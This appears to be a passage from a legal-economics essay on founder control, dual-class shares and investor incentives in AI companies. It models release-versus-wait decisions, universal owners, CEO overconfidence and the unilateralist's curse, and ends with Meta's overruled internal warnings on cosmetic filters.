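Adams and Ferreira also found that the share of US operating companies going public with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. They exclude a tax-driven structure that usually has several classes of stock, which probably explains why their figure is lower than Ritter's 41%. Most of the growth came from venture-backed companies, and the recent wave is largely founder-led technology companies. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) gives two reasons for the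 growth. Venture capital lets founders build large companies before they list, so they don't need to sell control to raise money, and Google's successful listing in 2004 showed that the public would buy shares with weaker votes.

A model by Chemmanur and Jiao, described by Adams and Ferreira, supports part of Goshen and Hamdani's case. In it, a founder chooses between a project whose quality soon becomes clear and a more valuable one that looks worse at first. If every share carries one vote, the fear of losing control pushes the founder towards the quick project. Extra votes remove that fear, but they also let an untalented founder stop trying. In the model, founders with strong reputations choose extra votes in industries where slow projects are worth most, which fits the recent concentration of such voting structures in technology.

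Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner show that separating votes from ownership can make it easier to hand a company to someone better. In a single-class company, a more capable rival has to buy a large stake from the founder, who knows more about its value and may hold out for too high a price. If a small block of stock carries the votes, the rival can buy just that block, which leaves less to bargain over. But the founder still has to agree to sell, so the separation doesn't help remove a founder who wants to stay.

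In Adams and Ferreira's data, extra votes did not keep chief executives in office longer. Over the ten years after listing, those in office at the start served an average of 6.2 years at dual-class companies and 6.5 years at single-class ones. For founders the difference was about seven weeks, too small to distinguish from chance. The data do not separate dismissals from voluntary departures, however, and an average is weak evidence of what happens when a founder refuses to leave. Zuckerberg, still in charge fourteen years after Facebook's listing, is well outside the usual range.

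Adams and Ferreira still find the evidence inconclusive on whether dual-class shares make companies more valuable overall. But they think researchers have concentrated too much on entrenchment and too little on founders' visions.

Investors in Belgium seem to have minded unequal voting rights less when they had accepted them at the start than when a controller imposed them later. When Belgium abolished these rights in 1934, share prices rose at companies that had introduced them after their founding and slipped slightly at companies that had been set up with them, according to a study that Adams and Ferreira review.

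### Whether caution is a vision

Some costly caution fits the theory well. Suppose a founder delays an AI model for a year and gives up $5 billion in revenue. The founder believes that hospitals and banks will later pay an extra $8 billion to work with a company that has a clean record, or that the delay will avoid lawsuits on that scale. Investors can see the lost revenue but doubt the later benefit. This is an idiosyncratic vision in Goshen and Hamdani's sense, even if the founder cares about no one outside the company, because the founder sincerely expects the plan to be profitable, outsiders cannot check it, and all shareholders will share the gain.

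The theory does not cover a delay that protects people outside the company but never pays investors, because the founder is not pursuing an above-market return. The delay is not a private benefit of control in the ordinary sense either, since it makes the founder no safer than anybody else, although a reputation for conscience might be one. It creates an externality, a benefit to the public at the shareholders' expense. Goshen and Hamdani study how founders and investors divide control and profits between themselves, so a founder who wants to give up profits needs some other justification.

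Shareholders' consent might justify a founder in giving up their profits to prevent a catastrophe. If a company states in its charter and listing documents that it will do this, people who buy its shares have accepted the cost in advance. The consent has to be specific, because investors who backed a founder's plan to make them money did not agree to give it up for public safety. Another possibility is that shareholders were never entitled to profits made by exposing everyone else to a serious risk of death, in which case a founder who forgoes those profits takes nothing that belonged to them. This is the stronger argument for preventing a catastrophe, but it does not depend on a founder's special insight, so it would also justify the same decision by a hired manager at Microsoft.

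A controlling founder can often avoid choosing between these arguments by saying that safety will be profitable in the long run, and courts that defer to business judgment are unlikely to disagree. This helps a careful founder justify caution, but it also makes the claim hard to test. In the battery example, investors learn in the fifth year who was right. With AI, they may never be able to tell a delay that prevented a disaster from an unnecessary one.

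### Reckless visions

The definition of idiosyncratic vision doesn't require the founder to be right or the plan to be safe. A founder who believes that releasing models quickly, with little testing, will win the market also has a vision. If that founder shares the profits fairly, investors have received everything they were promised in the bargain. People outside the company are not part of that bargain, and limits on self-dealing don't protect them. The reckless plan fits the theory better than unprofitable caution does, because the founder expects it to make money.

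Adams and Ferreira point out that any arrangement protecting visionaries who are right also protects those who are wrong. According to *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025), a founder may pursue a "costly, fanciful vision" that increases their personal impact while exposing the company to excessive risk. The same article warns that hedge funds also have strong incentives to take large risks, because their pay depends on their returns. Moving power from a founder to investors would therefore not always make a company more careful.

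Goshen compares dual-class companies to motorcycles, which are more dangerous than trucks but better for some journeys, and which few people would ban. The comparison is fair for investors, who can own shares in a hundred companies, so that one great success can offset the losses from many failures. But the comparison works only if most of the danger falls on people who chose to take the risk. If an AI company causes a catastrophe, it will also harm people who never bought a share, and the profits of the other ninety-nine companies will not compensate them.

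Bebchuk and Kastiel's time limit would not reliably solve this problem either. Shareholders voting on whether to extend a founder's control would mostly consider whether the founder was likely to make them money. They might extend the control of a reckless founder whose company was growing fast, and refuse to extend it for a careful founder who had held back a profitable model.

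## How ownership stakes change the incentive to be careful

Two shareholders in an AI company can agree about how dangerous its new model is and still disagree about what to do with it. One may have nearly all their wealth in the company, while the other owns a small piece of every company on the market. Modeling a single release decision in simple terms shows how far apart their interests are and where a controlling founder's interests lie.

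### A model of one release decision

A company can release an AI model now or wait until it is safe. Waiting removes the danger but gives up the profit from being early. The decision depends on five quantities that nobody has measured, so the values here are illustrative.

- *G*, the company's gain from early release: $20 billion
- *p*, the chance that early release causes a disaster: 1%
- *L*, what the disaster would cost the company: $100 billion
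- *M*, what it would cost the company's investors through their other holdings: $2 trillion
- *H*, the harm to everyone outside the company, including *M*: $10 trillion

An owner with no other investments compares a $20 billion gain with a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion, and releases the model. A fully diversified investor, who owns the same fraction of every company, also counts the damage to the rest of the market. This raises the expected loss to $21 billion, so this investor prefers to wait. The expected loss for society as a whole is $101 billion.

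| Whose interests count | Expected loss | Best choice | Releases if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of this company alone | $1 billion | Release | 20% |
| Fully diversified investor | $21 billion | Wait | 0.95% |
| Society | $101 billion | Wait | 0.2% |

The last column is *G* divided by the total loss that each party counts. At a 0.5% chance of disaster, the diversified investor switches to favouring release, although society would still lose by it. At 0.1%, release is best for everybody. Above 20%, even an investor who owns only this company would wait.

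The gap between the first row and the last is a harmful externality. Early release may also have benefits that the company cannot charge for. If customers gained another $40 billion from having the model sooner, society would accept a risk of up to about 0.6%.

### Investors who own the whole market

Index funds come close to the case in the second row of the table because they hold shares in almost every large listed company. Supporters of universal owner theory argue that such an investor has a selfish reason to stop one company from damaging the others.

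Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, illustrated the theory with climate change. If BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, forced Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and their shares fell by 20%, its funds would lose $6.3 billion on the two companies. Using a standard climate model, Condon estimated that the funds would avoid $9.7 billion of damage to their other holdings over a century. Condon calls the calculation an oversimplification, but also notes that shareholders with more concentrated holdings seem to support climate resolutions less than big institutions do. This fits the theory, and would be odd if the resolutions were simply good for the oil companies.

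If the theory holds for AI, it is the best financial argument for dispersed investors over founders. A founder with most of their fortune in one company has little reason to care about *M*.

*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) gives several reasons to expect little from universal owners, and most apply to AI. Index funds count harm to large listed companies, but not harm to small farms, family businesses or people who own no shares. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people, but supply 8% of the revenue of the companies held by BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, most of the deaths in those regions would barely affect the funds. In the model, the diversified investor counts only a fifth of the harm outside the company, and so favours release at any risk between 0.2% and 0.95%,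 even though society would be better off waiting at those levels of risk.

Tallarita also objects that investors discount the distant future too heavily. At a discount rate of 2% a year, an investor who owned 1% of the world economy would pay up to $809 million in 2023 to create $1 trillion of benefits in 2150, but at the stock market's 7% it would pay no more than $2 million. This objection is much weaker for AI if the danger is near. Over ten years, the choice between the two rates changes the value of a future benefit less than twofold, compared with about 400-fold over the 127 years in the climate example.

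Conflicts between funds are more serious. The same asset manager runs hundreds of funds, some of which hold far more of one industry than others do. In the model, a fund gains from early release if it owns just 6% more of the AI company than a fully diversified portfolio would. Waiting would therefore benefit a manager's broad index fund but not its technology fund, and the manager owes a duty to the investors in both. Tallarita argues in *Fiduciary Deadlock* that such conflicts, and those between controlling and minority shareholders, will keep the theory from achieving much under current law.

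Finally, universal owners often lack the votes. Tallarita found that companies with an insider who owned more than 20% of the shares made up 61% of the total market value of the listed oil, gas and coal companies in the study. Such insiders tend to have much of their wealth in the company and are unlikely to give up its profits to benefit other people's portfolios. At Meta, Zuckerberg can outvote the funds.

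James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, based a lawsuit against Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors on this difference of interests. He argued that most of the company's investors are diversified and that the directors had harmed them by raising Meta's profits at the economy's expense. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the judge, Laster (2024), dismissed the case because directors under Delaware law owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. Directors may consider wider harm where it affects the company's long-term value, and a company can write a broader duty into its charter. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* adds that directors may still consider what diversified investors want, so the law allows a board to count *M* but doesn't require it to.

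Laster also cites a warning from the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock that what is good for a portfolio can be bad for the public. An investor who owns all the competitors in an industry gains if they produce less and charge more. Suppose that, in the model, $15 billion of the $20 billion gain comes out of the profits of other AI companies. A diversified investor owns those companies too, so early release is worth only $5 billion to it, and it would wait whenever the risk exceeded about 0.24%. This investor is more careful, but partly because competition would reduce the profits of its other companies.

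### A founder with a small stake

Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owns about 2% of the company and that the other six co-founders have roughly equal stakes. Holding back the model would cost shareholders $20 billion in profit and save them $1 billion in expected losses, for a net cost of $19 billion. If a founder with 2% could make that decision alone, the founder would bear $380 million of the net cost. A founder with Zuckerberg's 13.5% of the stock would bear about $2.6 billion, and a sole owner would bear all of it.

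Suppose the founder would give up $500 million of personal wealth to spare the world a 1% chance of this disaster. The same founder would wait with 2% of the stock but release the model with 13.5%. The control wedge lowers the founder's personal cost of waiting because other shareholders bear most of the loss.

A founder with a small stake also bears little of the loss when the company pursues the founder's personal ambitions. For example, a founder might be willing to pay $500 million to be remembered as the first person to build a superhuman AI. With a 2% stake, this founder would let the company lose up to $25 billion on a rushed project, because the founder's share of that loss would be only $500 million. With a 13.5% stake, the limit would be about $3.7 billion.

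Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, worked out this problem for companies in general. They compared two projects, one of which is worth less in total but gives the controller larger private benefits of control. A controller who owns a fraction *s* of the stock picks the worse project if the difference in total value is smaller than

(1 − *s*) / *s* × the extra private benefit

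Suppose the controller's extra benefit from choosing the worse project equals 3% of that project's value. A controller with half the stock rejects the better project unless it is worth at least 3% more. That threshold rises to 27% for a controller with a tenth of the stock and to 147% for one with 2%, so a stake 25 times smaller makes the threshold 49 times higher.

The private benefits in this theory usually come from running something bigger, so Bebchuk and colleagues predict that controllers with small stakes will expand their companies and keep cash that they should pay out. If 5% of an asset's value is a private benefit to the controller, a controller with half the stock will sell it only for at least 5% more than it is worth, and one with a tenth only for at least 45% more. This suggests that, in AI, a wedge between control and ownership will more often lead to larger data centres and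 more ambitious models than to restraint. A founder can also use the wedge to be careful, but few founders would prefer that to expansion.

Bebchuk and colleagues identify two limits on this behaviour. Controllers who treat shareholders badly get a lower price when they next sell stock, and the law restricts self-dealing. Neither limit does much to protect people outside the company, and the first may even harm them, since investors may well pay less for stock if a founder is known for holding back profitable models.

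Studies of share prices suggest that it costs investors money when a controller's share of the votes exceeds their share of ownership. *Separating the Impact of Dual Class Shares, Pyramids and Cross-ownership* (Bennedsen and Nielsen, 2004) examined more than 4,000 listed companies in 14 Western European countries. Companies with this gap were worth less, and the difference was largest for those with dual-class shares. But a low share price would not show whether a founder was wasting money or spending it on protecting the public.

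Sacrificing investors' profits for a mission can backfire, even when well meant. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, argue that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. The only earlier case they know of is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, and they conclude that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

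### What the founder stands to gain and lose

A disaster could also kill the founder, or destroy the company that gives the founder power and status. Adding these personal stakes to the model, a founder releases early if

*s*(*G* − *pL*) + *B* > *p*(*D* + *cH*)

Here *B* is the private benefit of releasing early, *D* is the founder's personal loss in a disaster, excluding the fall in the shares, and *c* is how much the founder cares about each dollar of harm to other people. Suppose *D* is $10 billion, so the founder would pay $100 million to avoid a 1% chance of that loss. The table shows how large *c* must be for the founder to choose to wait.

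| Founder's stake | Private benefit of early release | Concern needed per dollar of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 0.3 cents |
| 2% | $5 billion | 5.3 cents |
| 13.5% | None | 2.5 cents |
| 13.5% | $5 billion | 7.5 cents |
| 100% | None | 18.9 cents |

A founder with a small stake needs less concern about AI risk to act carefully, but a strong desire to be first can more than offset this. The founder with a 2% stake and a $5 billion private benefit from being first needs roughly twice as much concern as the founder with a 13.5% stake and no private benefit.

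Personal danger adds only $100 million to the cost of release in this example, and a hired chief executive would face the same danger as a founder. But a founder may have more to lose if the company collapses, because they may expect to run a powerful company for thirty more years, while a hired executive might have left within five anyway.

A hired chief executive usually owns less than 2% of the company, and so would lose less share value from a delay than a founder with a larger stake. But a board can replace the executive and end the delay, so a founder's voting majority matters more here than the size of the founder's stake.

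### Shareholders with a conscience

So far the investors in the model care only about money. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) object that real shareholders are ordinary people, many of whom would accept lower profits to avoid harming others. Someone who pays extra for an electric car might also want a company to pollute less.

In their model, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage. Shareholders vote for the clean option if they value a dollar of damage to others at more than 83 cents ($50 of lost profit divided by $60 of damage). Voting to wait in the AI example takes much less altruism because the harm is so large compared with the profit. Waiting costs shareholders $19 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected harm, so anyone who values a dollar of harm to others at more than 19 cents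 would vote to wait.

That threshold is the same for every shareholder. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for their share of the harm, so an owner of 2% weighs 2% of the damage against 2% of the profit. They chose this assumption partly because otherwise very small shareholders would always put avoiding harm ahead of profit. But a founder who alone decides whether to release a model could reasonably feel responsible for all the harm, as the founders in the table above do. A small stake therefore makes a founder more careful only if the founder feels responsible for more than their share of the harm.

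Hart and Zingales also explain how a company can become less ethical than most of its owners. Suppose a company is worth $100 because its shareholders would vote for the clean option, but would be worth $150 under the dirty one. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 and threatens to force out anyone who refuses, paying them $110. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will not determine the outcome, so they sell. The bidder switches to the dirty option and makes $30. Nobody has a financial reason to do the reverse, since it would mean paying $150 for a company and making it worth $100.

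Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They think takeover defences and changes in the law have made such raids harder, but that drift continues where boards wrongly believe they must maximize the share price. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the term to AI companies.

They suggest dual-class shares as one protection for a founder who wants a clean company, while a founder who prefers the dirty option can make takeovers easy and leave the outcome to the market. They prefer that shareholders vote on such questions, which would help with AI only if the voters knew enough about an unreleased model to judge the risk. They concede, as ProMarket reports, that maximizing market value might be the best workable rule if shareholders' moral views differ too widely.

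### Losses too large for anyone to pay

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, which ought to bring its interests closer to society's. But limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a court ordered an AI company worth $100 billion to pay $10 trillion, the company would pay what it had and go bankrupt. The shareholders would lose $100 billion, and the victims would bear the rest.

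Once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt the company, making it worse costs the shareholders nothing more. If a $200 billion accident would bankrupt the company, preventing it is worth as much to them as preventing an equally likely $10 trillion one. A company that wants to save its shareholders money will therefore work hardest on the accidents it could survive, or on the most likely of those that would bankrupt it, and has no extra reason to prevent the largest.

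Larger companies have more to lose. If the company were worth $3 trillion and the disaster would destroy it, the expected loss would be $30 billion, and even an owner with no other investments would wait. Debt has the opposite effect. If a company has $100 billion in assets and owes $90 billion, its shareholders can lose only $10 billion, and lenders bear any further loss. Bebchuk and colleagues compare shares in an indebted company to an option, which gains value when the outcome becomes more uncertain because the holder keeps the gains and can walk away from the losses. They add that the incentive to gamble is easy to exaggerate, since a risky project may also bankrupt the company sooner and end the option early.

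Limited liability weakens everyone's incentive to be careful, though not equally. The founder with 2% loses at most that stake, plus any personal losses from the disaster. A diversified investor also loses money as other companies lose value, but can't lose more than the whole portfolio. If the disaster killed most of humanity, there might be no courts to award damages and nobody to collect them.

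A charge paid before release would avoid this problem. Economists have long proposed taxing pollution according to the harm it does, and Tallarita presents a carbon tax as the traditional remedy of this kind. The equivalent charge in the model is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. Every owner in the first table would wait rather than pay it, as would a founder who cared only about money. A regulator could get the same result by forbidding the release. Laster, citing the former Delaware chief justice Leo Strine, thought regulation was a better remedy for externalities than corporate law. Strine (2025) stresses that outside regulation of companies' use of AI remains important. But the regulator would have to estimate *p* for a kind of disaster that has never happened, and if it estimated 0.1% instead of 1%, it would approve the release.

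## Founder overconfidence and the danger of relying on one judgment

A founder who wants to protect the public can still underestimate the risk, as a regulator can, and release a dangerous model. Better incentives do not correct an honest error. It therefore matters whether powerful executives tend to overrate their own judgment, and whether dispersed investors would judge any better.

### Measuring confidence by stock options

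In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) judged chief executives' overconfidence by what the executives did with their own money, since few would describe themselves as overconfident in a survey.

Companies often pay executives in stock options, which typically give them ten years to buy shares at the grant-day price. An outside investor would do best to keep such an option, since the price may rise further. But a chief executive's pay, savings and career already depend on one company, and the executive can't sell the options or bet against the stock. Once the price has risen enough, a cautious chief executive should use the options, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. One who keeps waiting presumably expects to push the price higher still.

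Malmendier and Tate applied three tests to the chief executives who led 477 large US companies between 1980 and 1994. They used each test only on executives for whom they had enough data.

| Sign of overconfidence | Executives who showed it |
|---|---|
| At least twice kept options into their fifth year although the stock had risen by more than 67% | 58 of 113 |
| Kept an option until its final year | 85 of 661 |
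| Bought company stock in more years than they sold it, over their first five years in the data | 97 of 158 |

The 67% threshold assumes a moderately risk-averse person with about two thirds of their wealth in the company. The second test identifies more extreme behaviour. The median option that executives held into its final year let them buy $353 worth of stock for $100.

Good private information probably doesn't explain why these executives waited. It should have made waiting profitable, but those who failed the first test beat the S&P 500 index only 46% of the time. A taste for risk is harder to rule out. The first test also correlated only weakly with the second (0.25) and the third (0.06), so the tests can't all be accurate measures of the same trait.

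### Spending and acquisitions

An executive who overrates the company's projects will spend too much on them. In Malmendier and Tate's model, an executive who overestimates returns by a fraction *Δ* keeps investing until the last dollar brings back only 1 / (1 + *Δ*) dollars, ignoring interest. If *Δ* is 25%, the last dollar brings back 80 cents. But the same executive thinks investors undervalue the company and is reluctant to sell them new shares, so a shortage of cash limits the overspending.

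The data fit this prediction. By the first test, overconfident executives invested about 23 cents more of each extra dollar of cash flow than other executives. By the second test, the difference was about 50 cents in the fifth of companies most dependent on selling shares, and not statistically significant in the other companies. For AI companies, this suggests that the need to raise money can restrain an overconfident founder, at least while investors are less enthusiastic than the founder. Meta's large advertising business weakens that restraint on Zuckerberg.

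Malmendier and Tate conclude that paying executives in stock is unlikely to solve the problem, because overconfident executives already believe they are serving shareholders. This complicates Sonnenfeld and Tian's argument that a controller whose fortune is tied to the company will look after it. An overconfident founder would gladly accept that tie, and would look after the company according to a mistaken view of what is good for it.

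Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, had earlier attributed bad takeovers to overconfidence and connected them to the winner's curse, a problem in auctions. Thaler (1988) explains the curse with oil companies bidding for drilling rights on the same land. Their experts' estimates of its value may be right on average, but some are far too high, and the companies with those estimates tend to bid the most, so the winner is likely to have overpaid. Similarly, the company that wins a takeover contest may be the one whose chief executive most overrates the target.

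*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) tested this idea on 394 large companies. Executives who had held valuable options into their final year made at least one acquisition in 16% of years, compared with 11% for the others, and their odds of making one were 65% higher. The gap was largest for acquisitions that were outside the company's industry and needed no external financing. Investors also liked these executives' deals less. The buyer's stock fell by an average of 0.90% over the three days around an announcement, compared with 0.12% for other executives. At a $100 billion company, that is a loss of $900 million instead of $120 million.

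Overconfidence is hard to distinguish from self-interest in a single case. Hietala, Kaplan and Robinson (2003), in *What is the Price of Hubris?*, calculate that the media company Viacom overpaid by more than $2 billion when it bought Paramount in 1994. They find the overpayment consistent with overconfidence, large private benefits of control, or both.

### The case for overconfident executives

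The same trait seems to help with inventions. In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, Galasso and Simcoe (2010) applied the option tests to 627 chief executives at 290 large US companies, mostly in manufacturing and technology. After an overconfident executive arrived, the company's citation-weighted patents were 25% to 35% higher. Galasso and Simcoe found no unusual trend before the arrival, which makes it less likely that overconfident executives joined companies that were already improving.

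*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2012) reached a similar result for 1993 to 2003. Overconfident executives took on riskier projects and obtained more patents even with the same research budget, but only in innovative industries. An earlier version (2010) found no sign that these executives' companies had lower sales, profitability or market value relative to assets. The researchers suggest that overconfidence does more damage in acquisitions because executives overestimate how well they can control a business they did not build.

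Boards of companies that depend on invention, as AI companies do, may be right to hire overconfident executives. A bold executive might even fund an unproven line of safety research that a timid one would drop.

But Galasso and Simcoe's explanation fits hired executives better than controlling founders. Overconfident executives underestimate the chance of failure, which offsets the fear of dismissal that makes other managers avoid ambitious research. A founder with a majority of the votes doesn't have that fear, so the same overconfidence could lead the founder to take more risk than is good for shareholders.

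Power also seems to strengthen the effect of overconfidence. In Galasso and Simcoe's data, overconfidence raised innovation more when the chief executive was also chairman and president. This is useful if the executive's ideas are good.

### Founders who trust themselves

These studies cover chief executives of large, established companies and do not compare founders with hired managers. There is still reason to expect successful founders to overrate themselves. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of working, and only people who put the chance at 10% or higher think it worth trying. If 1,000 of them try, about ten will succeed, and all ten will have overrated their chances at least tenfold. Some successful founders did see something others missed, but success alone does not show which ones.

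Malmendier and Tate list three conditions that psychologists have found to encourage overconfidence: feeling in control of the outcome, being strongly committed to success, and lacking a clear standard for comparing one's performance with other people's. All three apply to a founder deciding whether a new AI model is safe. The founder chose the project and has staked a reputation and a fortune on it, and nobody has a record of managing superhuman AI with which to compare the founder's performance. Even a founder who has judged customers correctly for twenty years has had no practice in estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

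A founder can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still be overconfident about their own company's ability to make it safe. Such a founder may conclude that the world will be better off if their company builds the most powerful models before a more careless competitor does, so their fear of AI may even give them a reason to hurry.

Malmendier and Tate recommend independent and vigilant directors, but their data offer mixed support for boards as a check. Among companies with plenty of cash, those with twelve or fewer directors made fewer acquisitions. In their study of investment, having more outside directors who ran other companies made little consistent difference to how freely executives spent company cash.

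### Why boldness is worse for safety than for profit

Hirshleifer and colleagues found that share prices were more volatile at companies with overconfident executives. Investors can tolerate this volatility and may even benefit from it. Suppose an investor splits $100 million equally among 100 bold companies whose fortunes are independent. Each has a 20% chance of returning ten times the money and otherwise returns nothing. About 20 succeed, leaving the investor with about $200 million, and the chance of an overall loss is below 1%.

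Now suppose each company's plan also has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The chance that none of the 100 does so is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Spreading money across many companies reduces the risk to the investor's savings, but humanity still faces about a 63% chance of such a catastrophe.

Safety also differs from profit in that the possible improvement is limited. An investor's gains have no limit, while the losses do. If an ordinary manager would run a 1% risk of catastrophe, even a perfectly careful founder can lower it by only one percentage point, while a reckless one can raise it by many.

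Suppose that ordinary managers would run a 1% risk, careful founders 0.1% and reckless founders 10%, and that there are equally many careful and reckless founders. The founders' average risk is then about 5%, five times that of the managers, even though half of the founders are far safer than the managers. If founders' judgments vary more than those of managers who must persuade a board, this is a reason to prefer the managers, even if founders are no more likely to be reckless than careful.

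The argument weakens as the ordinary level of risk rises. Someone who thinks ordinary managers would run a 50% risk should worry less about how much founders vary, because a careful founder could cut that risk by 45 percentage points and a reckless one could add at most 50. So people who think AI companies normally behave very dangerously have more reason to gamble on an unusual founder than people who think they are fairly safe.

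### Five founders and one dangerous release

If several companies can release the same kind of model, the founder who most underestimates the danger may decide for everyone whether it is released. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when each of several people can act alone on something that affects everybody, even if none of them is selfish.

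Suppose five founders each have a model ready to release, and all five want what is best for the world. Early release would bring the world $100 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost it $10 trillion, so early release is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below 1%. The true risk is 2%, but nobody knows this.

| Founder | Estimated risk | Net benefit of release, as the founder sees it | Decision |
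|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | $50 billion | Release |
| B | 1.5% | –$50 billion | Wait |
| C | 2% | –$100 billion | Wait |
| D | 3% | –$200 billion | Wait |
| E | 5% | –$400 billion | Wait |

Founder A releases the model, at an expected net cost to the world of $100 billion. The other four judged correctly that they should wait, and the average of all five estimates was 2.4%, but none of the four could stop A.

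Bostrom and colleagues describe the general case with a simple formula. Let *V* be the true value of an action, and suppose that each of *N* people estimates it with an independent random error. *F* gives the probability that an error is no larger than a given amount. When *V* is negative, the chance that at least one person wrongly thinks the action worthwhile is

1 − *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If an action's harm equals one standard deviation of the errors in people's estimates of its value, a single person will take it about 16% of the time. If four people can each act alone, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. If the five hold a majority vote and respect the result, the chance falls to about 3%.

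People can reduce the problem without voting or even talking to each other. A founder who knows that others have held back should consider that their own estimate is probably the most optimistic, and demand a wider margin of safety. Under Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions, each of four people should act only if they estimate the action's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero. But an overconfident founder is unlikely to doubt their own judgment enough to do this.

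The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block an action. If five directors could each veto a model's release, and their estimates of its value had independent, normally distributed errors, at least one would wrongly block a model whose true benefit was one standard deviation of those errors 58% of the time. Adding vetoes inside a company therefore makes it more cautious but doesn't always improve its decisions. Companies can't veto each other's releases unless a government creates a way to do so.

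### Whether acting alone has usually been good

Many people who ignored their peers turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, judged by history, a rule of deferring to others might have done more harm than good. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses that concession to defend acting alone. But successes may be easier to remember than failures. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for sport, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

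*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the theory but argues that society often manages the problem well. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later trials exist to catch the dangers. Markets likewise need entrepreneurs who try things that most people consider worthless, even though most of those entrepreneurs will fail.

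This is a defense of overconfident founders in ordinary business, where customers and competitors correct their mistakes. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. He also singles out large technology companies because they can give an innovation to so many people at once that regulators may not be able to withdraw it. AI regulation has changed since 2016, but if a model caused an irreversible catastrophe, there would still be no later chance to correct the error.

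### When more opinions help

The unilateralist's curse does not depend on founder control. If dispersed investors owned all five companies, the company with the most optimistic managers could still release first. Founder control makes the problem worse only if one person's estimate is less reliable than one a company would reach by consulting several people.

Averaging can make estimates much more accurate. If each of the five companies based its decision on the average of nine people's estimates instead of one person's, and all the errors were independent, the chance that at least one company makes the harmful release would fall from 58% to below 1%, because the errors would mostly cancel out.

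In practice people in the same company read the same test results, and investors listen to the same presentations and analysts. If any two people's errors have a correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average of *n* estimates, relative to the variance of one, is

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*

Adding people shrinks the second term but not the first. If *ρ* is 0.5 within each company and errors are still independent between companies, nine people per company lower the chance of a harmful release only to about 38%, and a thousand lower it to 34%. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few extra opinions, so adding hundreds more shareholders barely reduces the risk.

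If all investors underestimate the danger because they hope for the same profits, adding more investors will not make their average estimate more accurate. Bostrom and colleagues therefore expect a majority vote to reduce bias only where people's biases are at least partly independent.

When voters are poorly informed, a majority decision can be less reliable than one member's judgment. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem holds that if each person is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. When errors are still independent but each person is more likely to be wrong, adding people makes the majority less reliable. For example, if each has a 40% chance of correctly judging whether a model is safe, a majority vote of five people is right 32% of the time, and a vote of 101 only about 2%.

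Investors rarely see the evidence about an unreleased model, so a founder who has read the test results might well judge its danger better than a million shareholders. Employees and directors are more promising advisers if they know the model, have separate sources of information and do not depend on the founder's approval. At a founder-controlled company, however, they still have to persuade the founder.

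## What happened when technology leaders overrode internal warnings

An employee who spots a danger has to get a warning to someone with the power to act. Managers may soften or drop the warning before it reaches the leader, or the leader may hear it in full and reject it. Founder control matters most in the second case, because employees cannot appeal to anyone above a controlling founder.

### Meta's cosmetic-surgery filters

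In November 2019, a vice president of product design at Meta emailed other executives proposing a ban on Instagram filters that alter people's faces to imitate plastic surgery, citing mental health experts. Silicon Republic, summarizing court documents, reports that the proposal had unanimous support until one executive said Zuckerberg questioned whether the filters "represent real harm".

On 2 April 2020, Meta executives were due to discuss a ban on plastic surgery filters. Zuckerberg had received memos on what independent experts had told the company about eating disorders and body dysmorphia, a condition in which people fixate on imagined flaws in their appearance. According to a lawsuit by more than 30 states, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Zuckerberg personally nixed ban on harmful plastic surgery filters, lawsuit claims* (2023), he cancelled the meeting, vetoed the ban and dismissed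 the concerns as "paternalistic".

More of the dispute came out in August 2026, when a Nashville jury heard Tennessee's own case against Meta. Hughes (2026) reported in *Multiple Meta executives were against cosmetic beauty filters, Tennessee jury hears* that emails showed several executives opposed the filters and planned to confront Zuckerberg. A former executive who had overseen responsible innovation at Meta testified that Zuckerberg had shut out her concerns about harm to teenagers, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*. She also said that Meta's employees generally meant well on safety.

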